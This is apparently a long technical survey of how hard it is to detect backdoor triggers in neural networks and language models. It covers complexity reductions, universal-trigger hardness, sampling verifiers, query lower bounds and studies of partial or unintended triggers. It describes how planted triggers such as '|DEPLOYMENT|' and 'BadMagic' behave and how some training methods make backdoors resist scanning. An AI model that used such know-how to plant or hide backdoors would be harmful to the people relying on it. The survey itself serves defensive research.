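A trigger of k tokens takes about k log n bits to specify. If a 3-SAT formula on those bits alone could express whether the trigger works, the search would be fixed-parameter tractable. But the standard translation of a network into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate, so the formula has far more than k log n variables.

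### Packing a formula into k flips

ETH did not exclude an exponent of k/10, which would make a ten-bit trigger easy to find. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) addressed such savings by holding that, for every ε > 0, satisfiability takes more than 2^((1−ε)N) time at some clause length. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Brunner and colleagues point out that a related hypothesis is still open. It holds that no algorithm solves formulas with no limit on clause length in 2^((1−ε)N) time multiplied by a polynomial in the number of clauses, for any ε > 0.

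That hypothesis is enough to limit trigger search, even in networks with one hidden layer. We can divide the N variables of a formula into k blocks and give the network one input bit for each possible setting of each block. With N = 60 and k = 4, each block has 15 variables and 32,768 settings, so the network has 131,072 input bits. Setting one bit to 1 in each block selects values for all 60 variables, much like choosing four tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768.

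The hidden layer has two kinds of neuron:

- For each clause, a neuron computes relu(1 − s), where s is the number of selected settings that satisfy the clause. Its value is 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 otherwise.
- For each block, a neuron computes relu(1 − b), where b is the number of selected settings in the block. Its value is 0 if the block has a selected setting and 1 otherwise.

The output is 1 only if all these neurons are 0. The output is 0 on the all-zero input. To change the output to 1 with at most k flips, the tester must select exactly one setting in each block, and these settings must together satisfy the formula.

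Since n is about k·2^(N/k), n^k is about 2^N times a factor that depends only on k. A search that took n^((1−ε)k) time would therefore solve the formula in about 2^((1−ε)N) time, contradicting the hypothesis. For this to hold, k must be a constant large enough that the time spent running the network doesn't cancel the saving. For a four-token trigger with a vocabulary of 49,152, lowering the exponent by 10% would reduce 5.8 × 10^18 candidates to 7.8 × 10^16, a 75-fold saving.

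Lampis (2024) proved in *Circuits and Backdoors* that, for general circuits, weighted circuit satisfiability has an n^((1−ε)k) algorithm for some ε > 0 if and only if ordinary circuit satisfiability on N inputs has an algorithm that beats brute force, taking 2^((1−δ)N) time for some δ > 0. To get from the weighted algorithm to the ordinary one, the packing works as above, with the circuit in place of the clauses. To get from the ordinary algorithm to the weighted one, the k positions that hold ones can be listed in k log₂ n bits. An algorithm that beats brute force on those bits takes 2^((1−δ)k log₂ n) = n^((1−δ)k) time.

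Because circuits and finite-precision ReLU networks can simulate each other, the equivalence also covers k-bit flips in networks of unlimited depth. A scanner that reduced the exponent in the running time by a fixed fraction for all such networks would be a breakthrough in circuit satisfiability.

### How firm the assumptions are

| Assumption | Running time it excludes for k flips | Status, December 2026 |
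|---|---|---|
| FPT ≠ W[1] | f(k)·n^c | open |
| SH | 2^O(k)·n^(k^(1−ε)) | open |
| ETH | f(k)·n^o(k) | false |
| k × k Clique Hypothesis | f(k)·n^o(k) | open |
| SETH | n^((1−ε)k), one hidden layer | false |
| Brute force is optimal for formulas with clauses of any length | n^((1−ε)k), one hidden layer | open |
| Brute force is optimal for general circuits | n^((1−ε)k), any number of layers | open |

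The last assumption is safer than the one above it. A formula is a simple kind of circuit, so an algorithm that beat brute force on all circuits would also beat it on all formulas. In 2024, Lampis noted that many researchers doubted SETH and suggested the circuit version as a more plausible replacement. He grouped problems by how hard it is to check one candidate. Checking a candidate for weighted circuit satisfiability means evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which is as hard as any polynomial-time computation, so the problem belongs to his hardest group.

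None of the open assumptions is close to being a theorem. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has even proved that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly. (A tester who sees only outputs faces limits that need no hypothesis, because the proofs count queries instead of computing steps.)

### Faster algorithms for clique

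For clique itself, algorithms reduce the exponent of the running time by a fixed fraction. One example is detecting a triangle, which is a clique of three vertices. A graph with n vertices has an n × n adjacency matrix A, whose entry (i, j) is 1 if vertices i and j are joined and 0 otherwise. Entry (i, j) of A² is the number of neighbours that i and j share. The graph has a triangle exactly when two joined vertices share a neighbour, so one matrix multiplication is enough to detect one.

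The schoolbook method multiplies matrices in n³ steps, the same as trying all triples. Faster methods take about n^ω steps, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the current bound as ω ≤ 9/4.

The search for a larger clique can be turned into a search for a triangle in a new graph. For a 6-clique, the new graph has one vertex for each edge of the original, and two vertices are joined if their four endpoints form a 4-clique. A triangle in the new graph then corresponds to a 6-clique in the original. The new graph has at most n² vertices, so the search takes about n^4.5 steps instead of n^6. For n = 1,000, that is about 3 × 10^13 steps instead of 10^18, ignoring constant factors, which are very large for the fastest methods. In general, the exponent for a k-clique falls from k to ωk/3, or 0.75k.

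This was the best known approach for decades. Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026) report in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space* that Vassilevska Williams and Zamir improved on it in November 2026, lowering the exponent to (ω/3 − c)k for some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large k. The paper's own algorithm saves less time but needs very little memory. At n = 1,000, going from n^6 to n^5.97 cuts the running time by about 19%, again ignoring constants.

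A lower exponent can save even less. Another standard hypothesis held that 3SUM, the problem of finding three of n numbers that add up to zero, takes about n² time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* lists it among several conjectures refuted in October 2026. The bounds on trigger search don't use it. A tiny saving is enough to refute a hypothesis of this kind. If a problem were thought to need n³ time, an algorithm with an exponent of 2.9995 would refute that. At n = 100,000, n^0.0005 is about 1.006, so that algorithm would save about 0.6% of the time, and it wouldn't halve the time until n reached 2^2000.

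The savings for clique don't extend to every network. They rely on a clique being a set of conditions on pairs, which correspond to hidden neurons that each read two bits. Replacing these neurons with relu(x_a + x_b + x_c − 2) gives conditions on triples, and the problem becomes finding a hyperclique, the equivalent of a clique when each edge joins three or more vertices. Ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't solve this problem, but *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) gives another algebraic method that is faster than exhaustive search. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lowers the exponent to (1 − ε_h)k, where h is the number of vertices in each edge. A fixed saving for networks built from clause neurons, which can read any number of bits, would still contradict an open hypothesis.

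### Quantum search

All these assumptions concern ordinary computers. Grover's quantum search algorithm finds a working candidate among M possibilities in about (π/4)√M runs, whatever the structure of the model. For a trigger of k tokens, this reduces the exponent from k to roughly k/2. With a vocabulary of 49,152, a four-token trigger takes about 1.9 × 10^9 runs instead of 5.8 × 10^18, which is slightly fewer than an ordinary search needs for two tokens. A ten-token trigger still takes about 2 × 10^23.

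The tester would have to run the whole model on a quantum computer, because ordinary access to its outputs is not enough, and no existing machine can do this for a language model. The runs also have to happen one after another, so dividing the search among 10,000 quantum computers makes it only 100 times faster, whereas dividing an ordinary search among 10,000 ordinary computers makes it 10,000 times faster.

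### When the inputs are real numbers

With real-valued inputs, the exponent may depend on the input dimension d, which is the number of inputs that can vary, instead of k. The number k counts the positions that a trigger changes out of a possibly much larger n. Froese and co-authors used d as the parameter in their ICLR 2026 paper on zonotopes and network verification. If a trigger covers k grey pixels in a known place and the rest of the image is fixed, d equals k. If the whole image can vary, d equals n, even if each pixel changes only slightly.

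Searching over d real inputs is hard because the network behaves differently in different regions of the input space, whereas searching over k bit flips is hard because of the choice of which positions to change. Each neuron in a single hidden layer switches on along a flat boundary, and m such boundaries divide d-dimensional space into at most about m^d regions. Within a region the output is a linear function of the inputs, so linear programming can quickly decide whether it is ever positive there. With 1,000 neurons and d = 4, there are up to 4.2 × 10^10 regions to check.

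The problem is W[1]-hard in d, so no algorithm can remove d from the exponent of the network's size unless FPT = W[1]. Froese and co-authors also concluded that enumeration is essentially optimal under ETH, but that conclusion now needs another assumption. Stored images avoid this difficulty because each pixel has only 256 values, so the number of combinations doesn't grow with the number of neurons.

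## Triggers that must work on every input

A change that flips the model's output on one photograph may do nothing on the next. An attacker who puts a yellow square on stop signs wants it to work on any street and in any light. A scanner for planted triggers therefore has to determine whether a single patch makes the model assign the attacker's target class to every input carrying it.

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Adrian Wurm calls this problem TRIGGER. An instance consists of a network, the region of the input that the patch covers, a finite alphabet G of values for each position in the region, a set of allowed inputs and a target class. The answer is yes if some choice of values for the region makes the network output the target class on every allowed input.

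### "There is" and "for all"

The order of the quantifiers matters, because "there is a patch that works for all inputs" is a stronger condition than "for each input, there is a patch that works". Suppose a network reads two bits, u and v, and outputs the target class when they differ, and the patch covers u. Setting u to the opposite of v always produces the target class, but the network has no universal trigger because no single value of u works for both values of v.

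Complexity theorists sort problems by such quantifiers. NP covers "there is" questions, where a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, and coNP covers "for all" questions, where a fast algorithm can check a proposed counterexample. Questions of the form "there is a y such that for all z" belong to Σ2P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further alternation adds a level. Theorists generally believe the levels are all different. If two neighbouring levels were equal, the hierarchy would collapse to that level.

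The problem's level in the polynomial hierarchy also matters in practice. De Haan and Szeider (2013) point out in *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* that programs called SAT solvers routinely handle logical formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and that one call to such a solver can settle any problem in NP or coNP. No polynomial-time translation can reduce a Σ2P-complete problem to a single SAT call unless the hierarchy collapses.

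### Turning a formula into a trigger

Wurm proved that TRIGGER is Σ2P-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in Σ2P because a machine can guess the patch, and checking that the patch works on every input is in coNP.

The hardness proof starts from a standard Σ2P-complete problem about a formula ψ with two groups of variables, u and v. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the u variables makes ψ true for every setting of the v variables. The negation of ψ, called φ, is a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, so this is equivalent to deciding whether some setting of the u variables makes φ unsatisfiable.

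The network has one input for each variable and counts the clauses of φ that the input satisfies. This count is the ordinary class's score, and the target class's score is always m − ½. The network therefore outputs the target class exactly when at least one clause fails. The patch covers the u variables, so a universal trigger is a setting of them that leaves φ unsatisfiable.

For example, let φ be (u OR v) AND (u OR NOT v). This formula has two clauses, so the target class has a score of 1.5.

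| u (patch) | v (rest of the input) | Clauses satisfied | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | target |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | target |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | ordinary |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ordinary |

Here u = 0 is a universal trigger and u = 1 is not.

The rest of the input can also take fractional values, and the proof has to ensure that these don't defeat a trigger. For each variable z, the network computes a "true" signal, 2z − 1, and a "false" signal, 1 − 2z, both clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Neither signal is stronger at a fractional value than at the 0 or 1 it rounds to, so a fractional input never satisfies more clauses than its rounded version. Two hidden layers are enough for the whole count.

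### Scanners built from verification calls

Robustness certification means checking whether every input in a given region around some x gets the same class. This problem has only one quantifier, "for all", so it is one level lower, in coNP. Checking a given patch is the same type of problem, with the patch fixed and the rest of the input free to vary. An obvious scanner design is therefore to search over patches and call a robustness verifier on each one.

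Wurm's theorem limits how much such a scanner can shorten the outer search. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, any scanner that makes only polynomially many verifier calls must give a wrong answer to TRIGGER, or none, on some networks. Gradient-based scanners have the same design but use a heuristic for the outer search. Like the earlier hardness results, the theorem covers only the worst case.

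### Short patches

"Polynomially many" here allows patches of any length, and the hardness proof uses one patch position for each u variable. If the patch covers k known positions, the tester can try all |G|^k patches with one verification call each. With a fixed alphabet, the number of calls depends only on k, so the second-level hardness comes from long patches.

A tester can merge these calls into one. The network has no universal trigger exactly when every candidate patch has some input that defeats it. The tester can therefore make one copy of the network for each patch, give each copy its own input, and use a single solver call to look for inputs that defeat all the patches. De Haan and Szeider use the same idea in logic programming, where k undecided atoms leave 2^k candidate solutions. The work is still large, because the solver must handle |G|^k copies of the network, but merging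 shows that the problem drops to the first level for fixed k.

If the patch can cover any k of the n positions, the count rises to C(n,k)|G|^k calls. Each call also takes much more compute than a test on one source input, which requires a single run of the model.

There is evidence that the factor of roughly n^k is hard to avoid. De Haan and Szeider define a class, ∃^k∀*, of problems that ask whether we can set exactly k of the x variables to 1 so that a circuit outputs 1 for every setting of the y variables. Finding a universal trigger of k freely placed bits is as hard as any problem in this class, even for networks with one hidden layer. To see this, take a formula ψ that is an OR of m terms, each an AND of three literals (variables or their negations), and build the network

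f(x, y) = step( (m+1)(Σ x_i − k) + Σ relu(l_1 + l_2 + l_3 − 2) − 1 ),

where the second sum runs over the terms and l_1, l_2 and l_3 are the values of a term's literals. The output is 0 if fewer than k of the x bits are 1, and 1 if more than k are. If exactly k are 1, the output is 1 when ψ is true and 0 otherwise. A patch that sets k of the x bits to 1 therefore forces the output to 1 exactly when ψ is true for every y. Any other patch of k bits fails on an input whose remaining x bits are all 0.

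Extra depth doesn't make this search harder, because the y variables can represent the gate values of a deep circuit. De Haan and Szeider also show that an FPT translation of every problem in the class into a single unsatisfiability question would yield a subexponential translation for the standard Σ2P problem. They considered such a subexponential translation out of reach without a new understanding of these problems.

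### Trigger values that no input can contain

Many scanners let trigger values vary continuously so that they can follow gradients. Wurm shows with a one-variable example that this changes the problem, because a continuous search would report a trigger in a clean network. Let φ be the single clause (u OR NOT u OR u), which is true for both values of u. At u = 0 and at u = 1, the network counts one satisfied clause, which beats the target class's score of ½. No patch with values 0 and 1 works, so the network is clean. At u = ½, the signals for "true" and "false" are both 0, so the count drops to 0 and the target class wins. Any value between 0.25 and 0.625 works.

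So the hardness proof doesn't carry over to continuous triggers. The continuous version is also in Σ2P, but whether it is Σ2P-hard is an open question.

Wurm suggests that the same effect may explain why gradient-based scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, though this has not been measured. The explanation also depends on the alphabet. A pixel with 256 grey levels can take the value 128/255, or about 0.502, so the false trigger would be a real trigger in such an image. The explanation is more plausible for text, where a continuous search may settle on a blend of two tokens that no prompt can contain.

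The continuous values include all the permitted ones, so a proof that no continuous trigger exists also rules out every real trigger. However, a continuous trigger can exist even when no real one does.

### Universal triggers that nobody planted

In research on explaining model decisions, Barceló and colleagues define a sufficient reason for a model's decision on an input x as a set of positions whose values in x guarantee the same decision whatever the other positions contain. Any sufficient reason of size k is therefore a universal trigger of length k. In their example, a journal's automated system rejects any paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Together, those two features are a universal trigger for rejection, but nobody planted it, so finding a universal trigger does not prove that there was an attack.

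Deciding whether a given input x has a sufficient reason of size at most k is also Σ2P-complete for ReLU networks. It is NP-complete for decision trees and easy for perceptrons, where the tester keeps the k positions that contribute most to the decision and checks whether they are enough. In a sufficient reason, the values come from x, so the tester only chooses positions, which takes at most C(n,k) verification calls, without the factor of |G|^k. As with triggers in a known place, the number of calls is polynomial for any fixed k.

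The complexity depends on what the other positions may contain. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that if the other positions take fixed baseline values, the problem is only NP-complete for neural networks. This case resembles testing a trigger on a single source input.

### Triggers that work on 90% of inputs

Planted triggers usually fail on some inputs, as the one in *BadNets* did. By the strict definition, a patch that fails on even one allowed input is not a trigger, and the allowed inputs may include random noise that no camera would record. A more realistic question is whether some patch works on at least 90% of inputs.

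Surprisingly, this makes the exact problem harder. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, studied sufficient reasons that preserve a circuit's decision with at least a given probability when the other bits are random. Finding a small one is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains the polynomial hierarchy. Checking a candidate now involves counting how many inputs keep the decision, because a single counterexample no longer rules it out.

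The same reversal occurs in simple models. For perceptrons, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy when it must hold for 100% of inputs. But *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the size of the smallest one for every threshold, unless counting solutions is also easy. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes a similar change for decision trees. Finding a sufficient reason from which no position can be dropped takes polynomial time at 100% but is NP-hard in the probabilistic version.

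Much of this difficulty comes from borderline cases, such as telling 90% from 89.999%. Wäldchen and colleagues also studied a version with a gap, where the algorithm may give either answer for candidates between, for example, 80% and 90%. Sampling can then replace the exact count. By a standard bound, about 920 random inputs are enough to tell a 90% trigger from an 80% one with at most a 1% chance of error. To keep the total chance of error at 1% over all 65,536 two-pixel patches in a known place, the tester needs about 3,100 inputs. The tester only has to run the model, without a verifier, but the result applies only to inputs like the ones sampled.

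The outer search is still hard, even with a gap. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0, where d is the number of input bits. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500.

### A verifier that samples images

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) combined sampling with proofs that cover every possible patch value. Their verifier tries to prove that no patch of a given shape sends a fraction θ or more of the images to a given target class.

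The method repeatedly draws K random images and checks whether any single patch would send all K to the target class. If a patch has a success rate of θ, the probability that a set has such a patch is at least θ^K, which is 0.59 for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. So if more than 41% of all five-image sets have no such patch, no patch reaches 90%. A sequential statistical test keeps drawing sets until the evidence is strong enough, with error rates set at 1%. If none of the sets drawn has such a patch, 95 sets are enough.

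For each set, the verifier goes through the possible positions of the patch and treats the patch's pixels as unknowns between 0 and 1. It then computes upper and lower bounds on the value of every neuron, a technique called abstract interpretation. These bounds hold for all patch values at once, so the verifier doesn't have to enumerate them. A 3 × 3 patch with 256 grey levels has 4.7 × 10^21 possible settings at each of 676 positions in a 28 × 28 image.

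If the bounds show that, for at least one of the K images, no patch at a position can fool the model, the verifier moves on to the next position. Otherwise, it uses a solver to check whether one patch could satisfy the constraints from all K images. The bounds are loose, so the solver's patch may not work. An optimiser then searches for one that does, and if it fails, the result for that set of images is "unknown". Because the patch only has to work on K images, the "for all" quantifier disappears and each check only has to determine whether such a patch exists.

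Pham and Sun tested 3 × 3 patches on networks that classify handwritten digits. They first ran only the inner check, on 51 cleanly trained networks and one set of 100 images. For 455 of the 510 pairs of network and target class, the check proved that no patch works on all 100 images. This does very little to rule out triggers that work on 90% of inputs, because such a trigger would work on all of 100 random images only about 3 times in 100,000.

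They ran the full procedure on six of the networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, the procedure cleared three of them for all ten target classes and a fourth for nine. The average time per target class was about half an hour for a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 10 neurons, and nearly six hours for one with five layers of 50. Lowering θ to 0.8 raised the time for the larger network to more than nine hours, because the share of safe sets then has to exceed 67% instead of 41%.

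The verifier also found triggers at θ = 0.8 for two target classes in a network that nobody had backdoored. Unlike the trigger at u = ½, these worked on at least 80% of the test images. Pham and Sun suggest that they are universal adversarial perturbations, changes that happen to fool an ordinary network on most inputs.

The last experiment used 45 networks trained on data in which 20% of the images carried a white square. 33 of the networks learned the backdoor, and the optimiser recovered the exact square in all 33, taking about 50 seconds for each. However, the optimiser was run only on images whose predicted class the square was known to change, and someone scanning a real model would not know which images those are.

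The guarantee covers only patches of the chosen shape that appear in the same place on every image. A tester can choose a larger square to cover smaller triggers of other shapes, but this makes an inconclusive result more likely. Scale is a bigger obstacle, since the largest networks in the full test had only 250 hidden neurons.

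## Counting queries when only the outputs are visible

Pham and Sun's verifier reads the network's weights. For a black-box tester, we can prove a lower bound on the number of queries without relying on FPT ≠ W[1] or any other unproved assumption.

### One working trigger among N candidates

Suppose exactly one of N candidate triggers works, and each query tests one candidate and returns only yes or no. In the worst case, the tester needs N − 1 queries. Each "no" eliminates one candidate, so after N − 2 of them two candidates remain, and nothing distinguishes them. One more query settles which of the two works. (If the model may have no trigger at all, the last candidate also needs a query.)

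Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. Every answer is "no" until the search succeeds, so the tester could have written the list of queries in advance. If every candidate is equally likely to be the trigger, the search takes an average of (N+1)/2 − 1/N queries, or about N/2, in any order. Accepting some risk of failure doesn't help much, because the chance of success after t queries and a final guess is at most (t+1)/N. A 50% chance still takes about N/2 queries.

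Models that behave this way are easy to build. Suppose the input has one bit per token at each position in the prompt, and let x_1, …, x_k be the bits for the k trigger tokens in their places. A single neuron computing step(x_1 + … + x_k − k) outputs 1 only if all k tokens are in place. A white-box tester can read the trigger from the neuron's weights, but a black-box tester faces q^k candidates.

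The table shows how long it takes to try every candidate trigger, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a known trigger position and 10,000 queries a second.

| Trigger length k | Candidates N | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^5 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 10^10 | 12 days |
| 3 | 10^15 | 3,200 years |
| 5 | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^13 years |
| 10 | 10^50 | 3.2 × 10^38 years |

With a thousand times as many machines, three tokens would take about three years, but four would still take more than 300,000.

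These times assume that only one candidate works and that a failed query reveals nothing except the failure. For many real backdoors, neither is true. (They also assume one candidate per query, although a single input can sometimes test many.)

### When any working trigger will do

A tester doesn't need to find the exact trigger the attacker planted. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, study what they call functional recovery, in which the tester succeeds by returning any candidate whose attack success rate reaches a set threshold. The relevant quantity is then the density of working triggers, ρ, the probability that a randomly drawn candidate works.

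Their baseline tester draws candidates independently at random. The chance that all L draws miss is (1−ρ)^L, which is at most e^(−ρL). To keep the total chance of failure below δ, the tester can allow a δ/2 chance of missing every working trigger, which takes L = (1/ρ) ln(2/δ) candidates, or about 5.3/ρ for δ = 1%.

The other δ/2 covers mistakes in judging candidates, since the tester can only estimate each one's success rate from a sample of source inputs. If no candidate's success rate is within η of the threshold, (1/(2η²)) ln(4L/δ) source inputs per candidate are enough. For a two-token trigger with one working candidate, a threshold of 80% and η = 0.1, each candidate needs about 1,535 inputs, and the whole search takes about 260 years instead of 12 days.

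A tester can use far fewer queries than the formula gives, because the formula has to allow for candidates that work on as many as 70% of inputs, and most random candidates do nothing. A trigger that works on 90% of inputs fails on both of two random inputs only 1% of the time, so the tester can drop any candidate that fails on both. Running all 10^10 two-token candidates on two inputs each takes about 23 days, plus some time to check the survivors.

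Random sampling needs 1/ρ candidates on average. If only one candidate works, ρ is 1/N and the average is N, as in the table. If 1,000 candidates work, every time in the table falls by a factor of 1,000. Searching for a two-token trigger then takes 17 minutes and a three-token trigger about three years, but a five-token trigger still takes 32 billion years. With this vocabulary, a thousandfold increase in ρ reduces the search as much as shortening the trigger by 0.6 of a token, since 100,000^0.6 = 1,000.

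The gain depends on sampling at random. If a tester works through a fixed list, all 1,000 working triggers could be at the end, so the worst-case number of queries barely changes.

The value of ρ also depends on what the tester samples from. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The paper reports that only one of 512 texts sampled from the model itself touched on the subject, and that text would not have activated the backdoor.

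### How common are other triggers?

Language models often respond to parts of a trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then tested random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, single tokens activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while the Phi models tested were less susceptible.

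This could raise ρ by much more than a factor of 1,000. If every five-token phrase containing a vertical bar worked, ρ would be about 5 × 10^−5 for a vocabulary of 100,000, compared with 10^−25 for the exact phrase. Random sampling would then succeed after about 20,000 queries, which would take about two seconds. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested pieces of the trigger without mixing them with random tokens, so the true ρ could be much lower.

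Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested shortened versions of three triggers planted in two 7-billion-parameter models. Llama-2 answered 70% of harmful requests with the full trigger "BadMagic", 66% with "BadMag" and 32% with "gic". For Qwen2.5, the rates were 50%, 38% and 6%. The results don't include a rate without any trigger, so the backdoor may not have caused some of these answers.

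Image classifiers, too, respond to patterns other than the planted trigger. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a single 3 × 3 patch and ran a reconstruction method repeatedly from random starting points. The patches it found formed a continuous set, and many worked better than the original. One model trained on a checkerboard patch also responded to the checkerboard with its colours swapped. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made several effective triggers without knowing the planted one.

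The most recent evidence on images comes from Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They measured how the planted trigger shifts a classifier's internal activations, then used gradients to find other image changes that produce a similar shift. Across three datasets, two kinds of network and four kinds of backdoor, these changes made the classifier output the attacker's target class on 63% to 100% of images. Many still worked after the defender retrained the model to ignore the planted trigger.

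These results show that other triggers exist, but not that they are common. Each change covers the whole image and is tailored to it, and the method needs both the weights and the planted trigger. Abad and colleagues don't report how often the same method succeeds on clean classifiers, which small tailored changes can also fool. One of their comparisons suggests that an undirected search would rarely find the backdoor. For one model, the directed method reached the target class on every image, while a standard attack that accepted any wrong class reached the target class on 1% of images.

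A 2023 contest showed that working triggers can bear little resemblance to the planted ones. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received the target strings and had to find the triggers for 80 of them. The winning entry scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the target strings, but only 0.167 for resemblance to the planted triggers, about the same as random sentences. Even simple black-box evolutionary searches, which repeatedly alter the most successful candidates, found strings that worked.

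*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that the gap between these two scores grows with model size. Some of the strings may be unrelated to the planted backdoors, since a well-chosen prompt can make an ordinary language model produce many outputs. *Patronus* (2025) also reports unintended triggers in several backdoored models and suggests that planting several triggers at once may create them.

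### What the wrong labels reveal

So far, each query has returned only yes or no. A classifier returns a label, which can carry information about which trigger would have worked even when the one tested fails. With c possible labels, t queries can produce at most c^t different sequences of answers, so a tester needs at least log_c N queries to tell N triggers apart. For ten labels and 10^10 candidates, this minimum is ten queries, compared with almost 10^10 for the yes/no queries above.

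Hwang and Seok show that the number of queries needed can be close to either extreme. They construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW, each with H models and H candidate triggers. Each model has exactly one working trigger, which no other model in its family shares. The tester knows how every model in the family responds to every candidate, but not which model is being tested.

The two families have the same success rate for every model and candidate. If the model under test is drawn at random, each query also returns each label with the same probability in both families. The families differ only in which models return which wrong labels.

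With H = 24, each family has 16 core models, numbered 0 to 15, and 8 auxiliary ones. In FAST, the first query returns label 1 for even-numbered core models and label 2 for odd-numbered ones. The next three queries reveal the remaining binary digits of the model's number in the same way. After four failed triggers, the tester can therefore identify the model and the trigger that works on it without ever having tried that trigger.

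In SLOW, the first query again splits the models into two groups of eight, returning label 1 for models 0 and 9 to 15 and label 2 for models 1 to 8. But if the label is 2, the second query may leave models 2 to 7, and from then on each query can single out only one model. The table gives the largest number of models that can remain after each query.

| Queries made | FAST, labels | SLOW, labels | Either family, yes/no |
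|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FAST therefore takes 4 queries and SLOW takes 7. If the tester learns only whether the target label appeared, it can't tell the wrong labels apart, and both families take 23 queries, which is the N − 1 bound again.

For H possible models, where H is at least 12, FAST takes log₂(2H/3) queries and SLOW takes H/3 − 1. With 3,072 possible models, FAST takes 11 queries and SLOW takes 1,023 (3,071 with yes/no answers). Even with a 50% chance of failure allowed, SLOW still needs at least 511.

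Hwang and Seok also analyse a version in which each model has two working triggers and shares each of them with a neighbouring model. The tester can then stop with two models left if one trigger works on both. At H = 24, the counts fall to 3 for FAST, 4 for SLOW and 11 for yes/no answers.

To show that trained networks can behave this way, they fine-tuned 168 ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each candidate trigger was a 4 × 4 black-and-white pattern in the bottom-right corner. For H = 12, 24 and 48, the classifiers returned the intended label on a fixed photograph for all 6,048 combinations of classifier and pattern. In each classifier, only the intended pattern reached a 90% success rate on 9,000 test images, and its rate was at least 99.97%. Accuracy on clean images was at least 94.52%, compared with 95.09% before the backdoors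 were added.

| Possible models H | FAST | SLOW | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The experiment shows that success rates and label frequencies are not enough to predict how many queries a search needs. Testers can't use the four-query method on a real model because they don't have a list of possible models and their responses. An attacker also has no reason to train a model to output wrong labels that encode the trigger's number.

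### Triggers that partly work

Even yes/no answers can guide a search if part of a trigger works on some source inputs. The tester runs each candidate on many inputs, measures its success rate and keeps the changes that raise it.

Hwang and Seok tried such a search on 24 sets of CIFAR-10 classifiers with planted nine-pixel triggers. A candidate was any choice of pixels to turn white in an 8 × 8 region, so there were 2^64, or 1.8 × 10^19, candidates. The search started from 16 random candidates and then mostly changed one pixel at a time, using a simple statistical model to predict which change would help. Each candidate took 96 queries, so the largest budget of 32,768 queries covered only 341 candidates.

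| Backdoor type | Recovered with yes/no answers | Recovered with labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| GRASP | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| BELT+ | 0% | 0% |

For BadNet, the ordinary kind of backdoor, 341 candidates were usually enough. The other two kinds, GRASP and BELT+, use extra training images to make near misses fail. GRASP's extra images carry the trigger with random noise added to its pixels, and BELT+'s carry it with one of its nine pixels missing. These images keep their correct labels, so a search that relies on partial success has little to follow. Because Hwang and Seok developed the search on the same classifiers, it may do worse on new ones.

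Seeing the labels made little difference. A tester can ignore them, so the best possible search never needs more queries with labels than with yes/no answers. A particular search may still use labels poorly, as the GRASP results suggest.

### What output probabilities add

Some interfaces also return the probability that the model gives to each label or token. These probabilities can show that a candidate has moved the model slightly towards the target, even if the label stays the same. In a test on 100 images, Abad and colleagues moved a classifier's internal activations step by step from their clean values towards their triggered ones. The average probability of the target class rose smoothly from about 7% to about 90% by the time the activations had moved 60% of the way.

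A tester who sees only labels can detect small improvements by averaging over source inputs, but this takes many queries. To tell a candidate trigger that works on 2% of inputs from one that works on 1%, the tester needs roughly 2,300 inputs for each (at 5% significance and 80% power). A tester who sees probabilities may need only a few. Qiao and colleagues use the target class's probability as a stand-in for the attack success rate for a related reason. The probability changes smoothly, so an optimiser can follow it.

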